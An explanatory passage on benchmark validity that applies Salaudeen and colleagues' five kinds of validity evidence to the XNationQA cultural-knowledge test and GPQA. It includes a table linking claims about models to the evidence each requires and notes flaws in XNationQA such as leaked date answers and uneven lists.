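Salaudeen and colleagues suggest starting with the claim someone wants to make. The tester first asks whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on questions about German parks, or an abstract quality, such as cultural literacy. The tester then asks whether the test measured that same thing. If it didn't, the tester has to decide whether the score supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate abstract quality. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs.

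They sort that evidence into five kinds, which apply to XNationQA as follows:

- **Content:** the questions cover the subject evenly, so that Spanish wars don't stand in for Spanish history.
- **Criterion:** the scores agree with an accepted measure, or predict a result that matters, such as how often users in Mexico get a correct answer.
- **Construct:** the test captures the abstract quality and little else. It should agree with other tests of shared knowledge more than with tests of maths.
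- **External:** the result holds in other settings, such as free answers or questions that don't name the country.
- **Consequential:** using the test has acceptable effects. If developers compete on XNationQA, they may train models on tables of birth years and neglect what people in those countries ask about.

Salaudeen and colleagues apply the method to GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. They take three claims of increasing breadth, from answering such questions correctly to a general ability to reason beyond present human specialisms, and grade each on all five kinds of evidence as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient. They acknowledge that the grades are subjective. The advantage of the method is that a test which fails to support the broadest claim can still support a narrower one. Four claims about XNationQA, from the narrowest to the broadest, need the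 following evidence:

| Claim about a model | Evidence it needs | What exists for XNationQA |
|---|---|---|
| It recalls these dates and places in this format | A correct answer key, options that don't reveal the answer, marking that reads every reply, and a margin of error | Scores for eleven models. The spacing of the years reveals most date answers, the key for the Wuyi Mountains omits Jiangxi, and some scores fall far below chance |
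| It knows these countries' parks, monuments, leaders and wars | Balanced lists, and similar scores on free answers and on places and people that the test left out | Four wordings per fact, but no free-answer version and no test on omitted entities. The lists are uneven, with 255 wars for Spain and 11 for China |
| It knows what people in a country expect one another to know | A survey in which most locals know the facts and most foreigners don't, and closer agreement with tests such as CulturalBench than with tests of maths | Hirsch's theory and the wedding letters, which concern customs more than dates. No human scores and no comparison with another cultural test |
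| It serves users in this country well | Realistic requests in the users' own languages, with answers that local people have judged, and proof that XNationQA scores predict the results | Nothing for the models that XNationQA tested. CulturALL has realistic situations, but it tested other models |

The fourth claim doesn't depend on the third. Salaudeen and colleagues note that a test can be valid for predicting a result even when nobody agrees on what quality it measures. If XNationQA scores reliably predicted how well models answer people in Mexico, a company could use them to choose a model for Mexican customers, even if hardly any Mexicans knew the dates. To show that the scores predict this, researchers would need evidence from Mexican users, not a survey of what Mexicans know about their presidents.
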